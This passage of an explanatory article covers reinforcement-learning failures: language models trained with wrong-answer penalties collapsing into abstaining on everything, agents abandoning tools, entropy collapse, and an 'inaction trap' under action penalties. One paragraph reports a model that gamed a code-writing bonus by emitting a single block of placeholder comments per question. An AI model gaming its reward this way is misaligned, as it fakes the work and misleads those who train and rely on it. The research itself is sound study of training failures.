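|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It learns to act well | The old network | Help, if the buffer stays |
| Few or none | It stays cautious | Missing data | Help only if the fresh network explores again and fails along the way |
| Yes | It stays cautious | Unclear | Little, until designers find the cause |

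Records of unsuccessful attempts can still be useful because Q-learning can combine good moves from different attempts. The agent whose buffer worked so well for its successor had performed poorly itself.

A reset alone cannot replace missing data. Suppose an agent with one safe and one risky option tried the risky one once, lost 100 points, and then chose the safe one thousands of times. Its buffer holds one large loss and thousands of zeros from the safe option. Any network that learns from those records will also avoid the risky option, however plastic it is. A reset could help only if the new network happened to try that option before learning from the old result.

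Old records can also become misleading if they cover a whole attempt at a task, because the result depends on how skilled the agent was at the time. A record of one step into the water remains accurate, because the water is as dangerous as before. But a fresh network trained on records of whole attempts would underestimate what a more skilled agent could achieve, so keeping the entire buffer could preserve the caution that the reset was supposed to remove.

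If the buffer has plenty of useful records but the fresh network still stays cautious, the cause could be the agent's observations. The island agent's picture-only network may have had this problem. Learning only from another agent's experience may also be difficult in itself. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an active agent and a passive one started with different random weights and trained on the same data in the same order, but the passive agent often did far worse.

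Designers can check for this by training another fresh network on the buffer of a similar agent that learned the task. If that network also fails, failure on the cautious agent's buffer is weak evidence that data are missing. Success on the cautious agent's buffer is easier to interpret, because it shows that the records were sufficient for at least one network.

Neither Nikishin and colleagues nor Mani and colleagues ran this test on an agent that had become inactive under penalties. Running it on the motionless robot hand or the stationary racing car would take some preparation. Both learned through policy-gradient methods that discard experience after each update, so designers would have to save records from the start of training, before the agents stopped moving.

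## Language models that learn to answer "I don't know" to everything

To discourage bluffing, developers can give a language model 1 point for a correct answer, subtract λ points for a wrong one, and give 0 points for abstaining with "I don't know". A model that followed Chow's rule would then abstain only when its chance of being right was below the acting threshold. Che and colleagues show that training can instead lead a model to abstain on everything, including questions it would still get right more than nine times in ten if it answered.

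Language models learn through policy-gradient methods, much like the robot hand and the racing car, but their training usually includes a safeguard called a KL penalty. It lowers the model's score as its behaviour moves away from that of the original model, before this training began. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) If the original model answers nearly every question, the penalty should keep the trained model answering too, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty has less effect as the model answers fewer questions.

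### What the collapse requires

This example uses numbers close to those in the experiments. The penalty weight λ is 4.5, so the acting threshold is 81.8%. One question in five is easy, and the model gets these right 95% of the time. The others are hard, and it gets them right 25% of the time. Answering an easy question gains 0.725 points on average, while answering a hard one loses 3.125.

The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns an average of 0.145 points per question over the whole set. A model that answers everything loses an average of 2.355. In the analysis by Che and colleagues, training makes such a model give up the easy questions as well only under three conditions:

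1. Answering every question loses points on average.
2. The questions share parameters, so an update based on one question changes the model's willingness to answer others.
3. Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

The first two conditions work together. The mathematical model turns a single confidence signal into a probability of answering, using a few parameters that all questions share. One of those parameters raises or lowers the probability of answering every question. In the example, the hard questions push it down with a force of 0.8 × 3.125 = 2.5, while the easy questions push it up with a force of 0.2 × 0.725 = 0.145. The downward push is about 17 times as strong, so the model stops answering easy questions because of its mistakes on hard ones.

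If each question had its own parameter, only the results on that question would change it, and the model would learn to keep answering the easy ones. If answering everything gained points on average, the shared parameter would rise. If the model had to answer every question during training, its probability of answering could not fall.

### Why nothing pulls the model back

Once the model has nearly stopped answering, the two forces that could make it start again are very weak, because both are multiplied by the same factor, which has shrunk almost to zero. One force is the points it would earn on easy questions, and the other is the KL penalty, which favours the original model's behaviour.

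Let v be the model's score for answering a question, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) be the probability that it answers. At v = 0, p is 1/2. The rate at which p changes with v is p(1 − p), so when v is very low, p is close to zero and barely changes with v.

If an answer earns m points on average, the expected reward is p × m, and its gradient with respect to v is p(1 − p) × m. The gradient of the KL penalty works out to β × p(1 − p) × (v − v₀), where v₀ is the original model's score and β is the weight of the penalty. The total push on v is therefore:

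push = p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

For an easy question, the expression in square brackets is positive and grows as v falls further below v₀, but the factor in front of it shrinks much faster. The table applies the formula to an easy question from the example, with β = 0.01 and an original model that answered 99.9% of the time. The last column gives the number of updates, at a step size of 1, needed to bring the answer probability back to 50%.

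| Answer probability p | p(1 − p) | Push towards answering | Updates to get back to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0083 | about 130 |
| 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.000018 | about 56,000 |

These figures are calculated as if the question had its own v. With shared parameters, the hard questions would keep lowering v at the same time.

Real training also estimates the gradient from samples. A common method draws a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards. With eight responses per group and p = 0.00002, only about one group in 6,250 contains an answer. In the other groups, every response is "I don't know" and gets a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Two of the possible causes of lock-in, the weak gradient and the lack of data, are therefore the same problem here.

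The KL penalty is also too small to discourage the model from abstaining on everything in the first place. Under the same assumptions, doing so loses about 0.07 points per question to the KL penalty but avoids losing 2.355 points to wrong answers. Che and colleagues calculate that, for realistic models, always abstaining scores higher than the original policy at nearly all the values of β that developers commonly use.

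An entropy bonus, which greatly increased the reward of the block-pushing robot in the CRAX tests, would not bring the model back either, because its gradient contains the same factor p(1 − p). Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would work better. The usual version averages over what the current model does, so answers that it almost never gives hardly count. The reversed version averages over what the original model did, and its pull towards answering does not fade. In the example, it would keep the probability of answering above about 0.4%, which is low but about 200 times as high as 0.00002. Che and colleagues derived this remedy mathematically but did not train a language model with it.

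### Ten steps to silence

For their main experiment, Che and colleagues used short trivia questions and Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They chose training questions so that 80% were hard for the model, which got them right only 15–35% of the time, and 20% were easy, which it got right at least 90% of the time. The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer instead of estimating it from samples.

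The median answer probability on 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. After 8,000 steps it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still answer the questions correctly. At several points the researchers forced it to answer each question 256 times, and it was right 94–97% of the time. At that accuracy, an answer gains 0.67 to 0.84 points on average. For 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, the model's accuracy was above the acting threshold with statistical confidence at every check.

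A control experiment traced the silence to the reward signal from the hard questions. Che and colleagues repeated each run with the same random numbers and the same KL penalty, but removed that signal. The median answer probability on the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 throughout training. They also measured the gradients on a fixed set of questions at the end of training. In the silent models, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the KL gradient was below one billionth. In the control, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

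This is a clearer case of lock-in than the motionless robot hand or the stationary racing car. The model could demonstrably answer the easy questions and would have received more reward for doing so, but it did not resume answering them even after thousands of further steps. The cause was early failure rather than inexperience. In the first few steps of training, the model failed on questions it was bad at, and it then stopped answering questions it was already good at as well.

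A larger model from the same family, with 7 billion parameters, did recover. The original version was already hesitant. When the prompt allowed it to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. During training, its median answer probability on the easy questions collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It rose again between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0. The control run started from the same point and reached 0.93 within ten steps.

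In the mathematical model, recovery can begin because the language model slowly learns to separate easy questions from hard ones even as it answers fewer questions overall. In the example above, the push on the shared parameter reverses once the language model answers easy questions about 17 times as often as hard ones, because its few remaining answers then gain points on average. It can learn the difference only from those few answers, so recovery takes hundreds of times as long as the collapse.

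The recovery was also incomplete. The mean answer probability ended at 0.65 while the median was 1.0, so perhaps a third of the easy questions still went unanswered. Che and colleagues ran the 7B experiment only once, so it is unclear whether larger models recover more reliably. The smaller model might also have recovered after enough steps, since their theory predicts that the period of not answering is extremely long rather than permanent.

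### Why the training reward looks healthy

A developer who watched only the average reward would see an improvement when the model stopped answering questions. In the example, a model that answers everything scores −2.355 per question, and one that always says "I don't know" scores 0. The best possible score is 0.145, so the model that never answers has achieved 94% of the available improvement.

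Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the average reward approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time, so after ten times as many steps it is about a tenth as far from zero. The reward curve therefore looks like that of a successful training run levelling off. In their experiments with the 1.5B model, the average reward rose during the first stretch of training in two of three runs, and the third run collapsed before that stretch ended.

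A better warning sign is a drop in how often the model answers questions that the developer knows it can handle. Such a drop is sensible caution only if the model has also become worse at those questions, which the developer can check by forcing it to answer them.

### How a common training method erases the penalty

GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method for language models, samples a group of responses to the same question and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The standard version then divides that difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Che and colleagues show that this division changes the penalty the model learns from.

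In a group of eight responses, suppose seven are "I don't know", which earns 0, and one is a wrong answer, which earns a penalty of −λ. If λ is 4.5, the average reward is −4.5/8 and the standard deviation is 4.5 × √7/8. Subtracting the average from the wrong answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score of −√7, or about −2.65. The score would be the same if λ were 100, because the difference and the standard deviation would grow in proportion. If the one answer were correct, it would score +2.65. So when answers are rare, a wrong answer counts as much as a correct one regardless of the penalty developers chose, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%.

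For a model that has nearly stopped answering, this weakens the downward push from hard questions. In the example, hard questions would outweigh easy ones by about 2 to 1 instead of 17 to 1, so the model could begin to recover without separating them nearly as sharply. But it would also learn to answer questions it shouldn't. With λ = 4.5, answering a question it gets right 60% of the time loses 1.2 points on average, yet training would push the model to answer such questions until about one response per group is an answer. Raising the penalty makes no difference at that point.

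Che and colleagues confirmed the main prediction with a four-parameter decision rule trained on answers they had graded in advance. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect. They left the division out of their experiments with full language models so that it could not cause the collapse.

Bottman and Oblomkov also left out the division. They calculated that in their easier logic puzzles, including it would let models keep making honest attempts at a payoff about 23% lower than without it, but they did not test this.

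Some versions of GRPO discard groups in which every response gets the same reward, and sample new ones until enough groups have mixed rewards. Che and colleagues prove that, for a given number of sampled responses, the reward signal still pushes the model towards abstaining exactly as far as it would without this filtering. The training signal in each update is stronger, but the model has to generate many more responses for each update.

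### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose a repair that removes the third condition. During training, the model must answer every question and report a confidence c, its estimated probability of being right. Only when people use the model do the developers withhold answers whose confidence is below the acting threshold.

The reward for each answer has two parts. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is:

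reward = αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The last part is the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts. A model that reports a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99 when it is right and 0.19 when it is wrong. If the model's true chance of being right is q, the gradient of the expected score with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), so training moves c towards q whether c is too high or too low. This gradient has no factor of p(1 − p), so it doesn't vanish when p is close to 0 or 1.

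With the Brier score alone, a model could raise its score on hard questions by becoming less accurate and reporting lower confidence. A model that is right 25% of the time and reports 25% confidence averages 0.81, while a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence scores a perfect 1. The term αY prevents this if α is greater than 1. With α = 2, which Che and colleagues used, the first model averages 1.31 and the second still scores 1.

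They trained the 1.5B model this way on the same mixture of questions. The share of easy questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model, again in a single run, reached 98% and 94% on the same two measures. Unlike the silent model, a model that answers everything during training keeps getting information about its own ability.

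The smaller model still withheld answers to about a fifth of the easy questions. Che and colleagues attribute this to how they estimated the model's confidence. They used a simple add-on that estimated it from the model's internal activity after it had read the question but before it had produced an answer. They did not test whether a model could learn to state its confidence reliably in its own words.

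The repair also requires wrong answers to be harmless during training. That holds when a program grades trivia answers, because nobody acts on the mistakes, but a robot that had to attempt every task would break things.

### Penalties that models can survive

Che and colleagues built their mixtures so that answering everything would lose points, and they tested one family of models on short questions with the choice to refuse placed at the start. They point out that such losses are plausible. When the factual-knowledge test AA-Omniscience launched with a penalty of 1, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. But curated training questions may well avoid the problem, and other studies have used the same type of reward without a collapse.

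Bottman and Oblomkov trained their grade-school mathematics model, a 1.5B Qwen, for 100 steps at penalties above and below 2.34, the penalty at which it would break even by answering everything. They then tested it on 500 new problems.

| Penalty λ | Relative to 2.34 | Acting threshold | Runs | Problems it abstained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | A quarter | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 times | 65% | 1 | 3% |
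| 2.93 | 1.25 times | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 times | 90% | 2 | At least 99% |

The run at 2.93 is the most informative, because answering everything lost points at first and the model kept answering anyway. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed the 75% it needed. Dropping difficult problems could also have raised that figure, but accuracy rose to 79% at the lowest penalty too, where the model hardly abstained at all. So the model mostly survived by getting better at mathematics before it stopped trying. (There was only one run at this penalty, and no control with random rewards like the one Bottman and Oblomkov used for logic puzzles.)

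At 9.38, the model needed 90% accuracy but stopped answering between steps 40 and 80, before it got there. Its accuracy had climbed to 80% in one run and 77% in the other. Early failure explains this result better than it explains the trivia experiment, because the model was still improving when it stopped. The same reasoning is behind their advice to start with a generous reward and cut it later.

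It is less certain that the silent models missed out on much reward. They abstained even on problems the original model had solved in all eight attempts, and answering those would probably have increased their reward. But eight successes are weak evidence of 90% accuracy on any single problem, because the model will get eight in a row about one time in six on a problem it solves 80% of the time. Unlike Che and colleagues, Bottman and Oblomkov did not force the silent models to answer.

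Their results also suggest that the model mostly chose between answering and abstaining for all problems at once. At the two lower penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its accuracy was too low to justify answering, and at the highest, it refused the ones it always solved. Only the run at 2.93 was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the others.

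### Selective abstention in Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained much more selective models in *Honesty over Accuracy* using the same reward, which they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Two thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest were hard.

The model trained without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right and 16% wrong. The third column of the table applies each penalty to those results to show whether a fully trained model would have benefited from answering every puzzle.

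| Penalty λ | Acting threshold | Average payoff of answering everything | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50–83% | 0.68 to 0.04 | Abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 91% | −0.76 | Abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300 |
| 20 | 95% | −2.36 | Abstained on everything |

The results fit the first condition for collapse fairly well. When a trained model could answer everything without losing points, the penalty led it to abstain selectively. When answering everything lost a few points, the model almost stopped answering but later resumed. When it lost many points, the model stopped answering and did not resume. With penalties from 1 to 5, wrong answers fell below 2%.

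At λ = 10, the model resumed answering the easy puzzles but kept abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues take this as evidence that it was learning where to abstain rather than losing ability. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that it was improving at the puzzles quickly enough to avoid getting locked into abstaining. Both could be true, and a control in which practice could not raise the reward would help tell them apart. The KL penalty cannot explain the recovery, because Mohamadi and colleagues had switched it off for these puzzles.

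The silence at λ = 20 meets the first two tests for lock-in. When Mohamadi and colleagues used a penalty of 20 to score the model trained at λ = 10, it earned 0.559 points per puzzle, compared with zero for a model that never answers. A nearly identical model therefore learned a much better policy for the harsher penalty by training under the milder one. The third test is harder to judge because training lasted only 312 steps, and the model at λ = 10 needed about 220 of them to recover.

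On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, a 4B model abstained on only 34% of the problems even at λ = 10. It got 2.75% wrong, down from 11.4% without a penalty. At its penalty-free accuracy, the model would have lost about 0.25 points per problem by answering everything, so an average loss does not by itself make a model abstain on everything. However, Mohamadi and colleagues report results for the version of each model that earned the most reward on test problems during the first 150 steps. Those results would not show whether a model abstained on everything temporarily or began doing so later.

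The results may differ from those of the trivia experiment because these models could reason about a problem before deciding whether to answer, whereas the trivia model had to decide with its first symbol. Working through a problem can reveal whether it is easy or hard, which helps a model learn separate policies for easy and hard problems. Reasoning does not fully protect a model, since the model at λ = 20 could also reason.

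Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their approach with a model that stated its confidence in words and abstained below the threshold, which is similar to the fix that Che and colleagues propose. On the competition problems, the models trained to abstain scored higher at every penalty above zero, especially at high penalties. Reporting confidence avoids the collapse, but training with a penalty can give better results when it doesn't cause one.

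A model that abstains too often, but not always, can become useful without retraining. When the puzzle model trained at λ = 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again, up to 64 times. Its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. This would not work for the collapsed trivia model, whose probability of answering is 0.00002. With 64 attempts per question, it would answer only about one question in 780.

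## Language-model agents that give up tools or stop acting

Many language models now work as agents that can run code, search the web or zoom in on part of an image. These tools are usually optional, so a model that uses one badly can stop using it and answer directly. Unlike a model that always says "I don't know", it still earns reward whenever its direct answer is right. This makes any drop in performance harder to notice, and sometimes performance doesn't drop when the model gives up the tool.

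### A model that stopped writing code

In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out to build a model that uses Python code and web searches to answer questions about images. In a pilot experiment, they applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads text and images. Early in training, the model occasionally tried to write code, but the code was often buggy or failed to run. The model gradually stopped writing code and instead produced a short chain of reasoning followed by a direct answer.

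A model can learn to stop writing code even if broken code isn't penalized, because policy-gradient training compares different attempts at the same question. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it answers directly and 40% of the time when it writes code. Its attempts with code score lower on average, so training makes them less likely, even if practice would have raised their success rate to 80%.

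The untrained model did worse with tools, so answering directly was initially the better choice. Hong and colleagues found that it scored 63.9% with tools and 78.5% without them on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images. On the mathematics test MathVerse, it scored 36.2% with tools and 45.6% without.

Hong and colleagues then added a bonus for writing code. At first the model wrote code that ran correctly, but it later learned to collect the bonus by producing exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.

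Training the model on examples before reinforcement learning worked. Hong and colleagues had stronger models solve problems step by step with tools, and kept only the solutions that reached the right answer with error-free code. They trained the model to imitate these solutions, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and formatting. With tools, its score on V\* rose to 78.5% after imitation training and 81.8% after reinforcement learning. On MathVerse, it rose to 47.1% and then 52.7%.

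The model still used tools less often as reinforcement learning went on, but the number of tool calls kept varying widely between questions. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to save tools for questions where they help. A drop in tool use is therefore not enough to diagnose lock-in.

The pilot is a plausible case of lock-in, since a similar model learned a better policy after seeing examples. However, some of the examples taught long written reasoning without tools, so the improvement can't all be attributed to tool use. Hong and colleagues also did not test whether the broken code caused the model to give up. They could have done so by automatically repairing its code during early training and checking whether it kept writing code.

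### When the model no longer tries the tool

Exploration collapse occurs when an agent's behaviour loses so much variety that it no longer tries the actions it would need to learn from. It is especially damaging when training compares small groups of attempts, because a group without a tool call provides no information about whether the tool helps. If the model uses a tool with probability p in each attempt, the chance of at least one use in a group of eight is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. The third column below assumes that only a fifth of the tool calls work.

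| Probability of using the tool | Groups with at least one use | Groups with at least one working use | Entropy of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 28% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 34% | 8% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 8% | 1.6% | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.01 |

The last column shows entropy, the usual measure of variety in a policy. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

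Entropy is zero when the model always makes the same choice and highest when all options are equally likely. Researchers usually average it over all the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model produces.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training unless developers intervened, and that performance then levelled off. They fitted a formula to the relationship between entropy H and performance R, with constants a and b that depend on the setting:

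R = −a × e^H + b

Under this formula, a model improves as its outputs become less varied. Lowering entropy from 0.6 to 0.3 raises performance by 0.47a, and lowering it from 0.3 to zero adds another 0.35a. Performance then stops at b − a because entropy can't fall below zero.

They also worked out that entropy falls when an already likely action does better than average, because training makes that action even more likely. Entropy rises when a rare action does better than average. If a model uses a tool 5% of the time, the entropy of that choice is 0.20. A few successes might raise the rate to 10% and the entropy to 0.33, while a few failures might lower them to 1% and 0.06. Early failures with a tool can therefore speed up exploration collapse, but so can success with direct answers.

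Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the training library's documentation page on the method, once entropy under ordinary training had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% on seven mathematics tests with KL-Cov and 45.8% without it. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only two points.

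Later work has found causes of low entropy unrelated to failure. Many training methods cap how far one update can change an action's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the cap on increases lowers entropy, while the cap on decreases raises it. The paper also attributes part of the fall in entropy under real rewards to training away incorrect lines of reasoning, so failure still contributes. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) adds that a collapse can last because low entropy also limits the size of the policy's gradient.

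*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes language-model agents whose entropy rises and falls in cycles during training instead of falling steadily. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) makes entropy follow a chosen curve by discarding some sampled responses, and reports better results than earlier methods.

But low entropy isn't always harmful. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. The accuracy of a model trained with Clip-Cov, however, fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, so almost none contained a final answer, and training had few successes to compare with failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of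 such training runs, describes some low-entropy runs as productive and advises developers to read entropy alongside test results.

Average entropy also can't show whether a model still tries a particular tool, because a model may phrase its reasoning in many different ways and never write a line of code. To detect that kind of collapse, developers have to count tool calls and check whether they work.

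### Is dropping a tool a mistake?

*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) compared ordinary training with a complete ban on tools. The researchers started with Mini-o3, a model that had already learned to zoom in on parts of an image, and trained it on 1,200 questions about the three-dimensional arrangement of objects in photographs, such as which of two objects a man is facing.

| Training method | Share of attempts using the tool, start to end | Accuracy |
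|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned | 0% throughout | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy bonus, tool banned | 0% throughout | 57.8% |

Mini-o3 nearly stopped using the tool although it already knew how to use it, so tool use can collapse without the failures a model makes while learning. Kim and colleagues also excluded attempts that exceeded the turn limit from the training update instead of counting them as failures. They suspect that training favours direct answers because these take fewer steps, but they did not establish the cause.

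The model lost little accuracy by giving up the tool. The bonus made it use the tool in every attempt, but accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with ordinary training. Although the model trained with the bonus zoomed in about three times as often, its crops for a given question overlapped just as much as the ordinary model's, so it was looking at the same few places more often.

The entropy bonus helped more, and the model trained with it also ended up using the tool in only 3% of attempts. Kim and colleagues applied the bonus only when entropy fell below a target, because a fixed bonus had either done nothing or led to garbled text. The bonus made the model look at more varied parts of the image during training. When they limited it to the first 60 steps, accuracy was still 62.5%. They conclude that tools can work as scaffolding, helping a model learn even if it can later do without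 them.

The evidence for scaffolding is mixed. Access to the tool added a substantial 5.1 points with the entropy bonus, but only 1.1 with ordinary training. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated runs, so chance could explain the smaller gain. The 62.9% is also the model's best score at any point in training, which makes the method look somewhat better than a score from a fixed stopping point would.

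A second study, *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found no such benefit from practising with a tool. The researchers trained two models with a zoom tool and tested them with and without it at 21 points during training. They then repeated the training without the tool. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% after training with it and 64.4% after training without it. The newer Qwen3-VL scored 68.1% and 67.8%, respectively.

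To measure how much the tool mattered, Ma and colleagues split each model's change in accuracy into two parts:

change with the tool available = change without the tool + change in the tool's advantage

When the absolute sizes of the parts are added up over training, the tool's part makes up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. Most of the improvement therefore came from the models getting better at reading images without the tool.

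As training went on, the tool caused fewer errors on questions the models could answer correctly without it, but the models got little better at using it on questions they couldn't otherwise solve. Ma and colleagues describe this as learning to coexist safely with the tool rather than master it.

Some of the missed tool calls did look like mistakes. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL had failed without the tool before training, it still failed 370 both with and without the tool at the end of training. It had not called the tool on 271 of those 370. Ma and colleagues examined 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool on 82.

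It is less clear that calling the tool would have produced right answers. The model called the tool on the other 99 questions and still failed. It zoomed in on the wrong place in 52 and answered wrongly from a good crop in 37, while the remaining ten were too hard even with the right crop. If it would have used the tool equally badly on the 82 questions, it lost little reward at that stage by avoiding it. It may have lost more by missing the practice it needed to use the tool well. Forcing the model to zoom in on those 82 questions, and then training it further, would show whether this was lock-in.

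### How penalties lead to the inaction trap

A reward for finishing a task does nothing to discourage an agent from harmful actions, such as deleting files or phoning a customer outside business hours. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) studied how to penalize such actions without teaching the agent to stop acting. They call the worst result the inaction trap, in which the agent avoids every penalty but accomplishes nothing.

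Li and Shi's method keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a separate score for the path the agent takes. A simple program checks each action against fixed rules, such as reading a file before changing it. It subtracts points for a violation and adds points for a required action. The method applies these points to that action instead of to the whole attempt, and scales the two kinds of reward separately so that neither overwhelms the other.

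The second score gives the model something to learn from when all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, and so get the same outcome reward. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ the path score and β the weight of the path score. The variance of the total reward R within a group is:

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When all attempts fail, the first and last terms are zero, so any learning has to come from Var(Φ). A penalty often creates that variance early in training, because some attempts break a rule and others don't. A reward for partial progress creates it only if some attempts get further than others. In one software-repair experiment, none of the 156 attempts passed any hidden tests, so a reward for passing some of the tests would have taught the model nothing.

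A penalty for breaking rules can teach a model to do nothing. Suppose eight attempts all fail, and two of them lose a point for breaking a rule. The average score is −0.25. The other six score 0, which is above average, so training makes them more likely, including any in which the model did nothing.

If one of the eight had succeeded and earned a point, the average would be −0.125. Doing nothing would still be above average, though by much less than succeeding. With three successes and two violations, the average would be 0.125, and doing nothing would finally be below it. In general, if success pays 1 and each violation costs λ, group comparison favours doing nothing whenever

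λ × average violations per attempt > success rate

A beginner usually breaks many rules and seldom succeeds, so it is the most likely to fall into the trap.

Li and Shi tested the extreme case on theorem proving, where the model writes a proof one step at a time and a program checks each step. With a penalty for faulty steps and no other reward, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Adding a reward for progress prevented this collapse in only one run of three. All three reward schemes without a penalty kept working in every run. None of the five schemes combined the penalty with only an outcome reward, so this experiment doesn't show whether an outcome reward alone would have prevented the collapse.

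The runs with nothing but a penalty were not locked in, because no policy could earn more than doing nothing under that reward.

### Keeping an agent active while penalizing violations

Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. **Penalize specific actions, not a lack of progress.** If every unproductive step costs points, the cheapest solution is to take no steps.
2. **Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.** The penalty should affect only how the agent does the task.
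3. **Reward the correct alternative.** An agent that loses points for changing a file it hasn't read should gain points for reading the file first.
4. **Make sure the agent can find the correct alternative, and can't fake it.** A few scripted demonstrations help with the first, and a fixed rule is harder to fool than a model acting as judge.

They also phase out the path score once the agent follows the rules reliably.

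The main test used TerminalBench, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with a penalty for destructive commands and five times without it.

| | With the penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |
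| Tasks completed | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |

The agent trained with the penalty was clearly not passive. It committed about one violation for every 20 productive actions, while the other agent committed nearly one per productive action. The penalty's effect on success is much less certain. Both agents failed most tasks, and five runs per agent are too few to rule out that the penalty halved the success rate.

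If Li and Shi had subtracted a penalty for each violation from the attempt's total, this agent would have been at high risk of the inaction trap. At 12.2% success and 3.71 violations per attempt, any penalty above about 0.03 per violation would make doing nothing score better than the average attempt. Applying penalties to individual actions probably helped avoid this, although Li and Shi did not test that part separately on TerminalBench.

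An agent can also become more active without becoming more successful. In another software-repair experiment, path scores raised the number of productive actions per episode from about 1.5 to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but the model still fixed essentially no bugs. Li and Shi attribute part of the rise to the scores themselves, which directly rewarded running tests and editing files.

The trap can also appear when rules have little to do with the task. In simulated airline customer service, the hard part is working out which change the customer wants and whether airline policy allows it. When Li and Shi penalized violations of general rules, such as acting without confirming first, the agent avoided the risky actions altogether and collapsed within a few training rounds. An agent trained only on outcomes raised its average reward from 0.09 to 0.50, but it paid no penalties, so its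 success does not prove that a better strategy existed under the combined reward. Rules tailored to the airline's procedures prevented the collapse but, on average, never beat the outcome reward alone.

Demonstrations mattered most when the agent would never have discovered the right action by itself. In one task, it had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions included the rule, and every method based only on rewards ended with a 0% success rate. Adding a single demonstration raised the success rate to 100% on new versions of the task.

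Hong and colleagues faced a less extreme form of this problem with code. Sampling more attempts can help a model that uses a tool 1% of the time, but not one that never uses it. The failure in the access-file task also did not come from caution, because the agent had never tried the action and so could not have been discouraged by the result.

The fourth rule's warning about judges is based on a small experiment. Li and Shi replaced the fixed rules with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken them. The model caught every violation, and 94% of the violations it flagged were real, but agents trained on its judgements still averaged 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 under fixed rules, and none completed the task. Success under the fixed rules averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 47 points over three runs, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would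 give. The fixed rules therefore reduced violations more reliably than they produced success.

### A penalty that made an agent explore more

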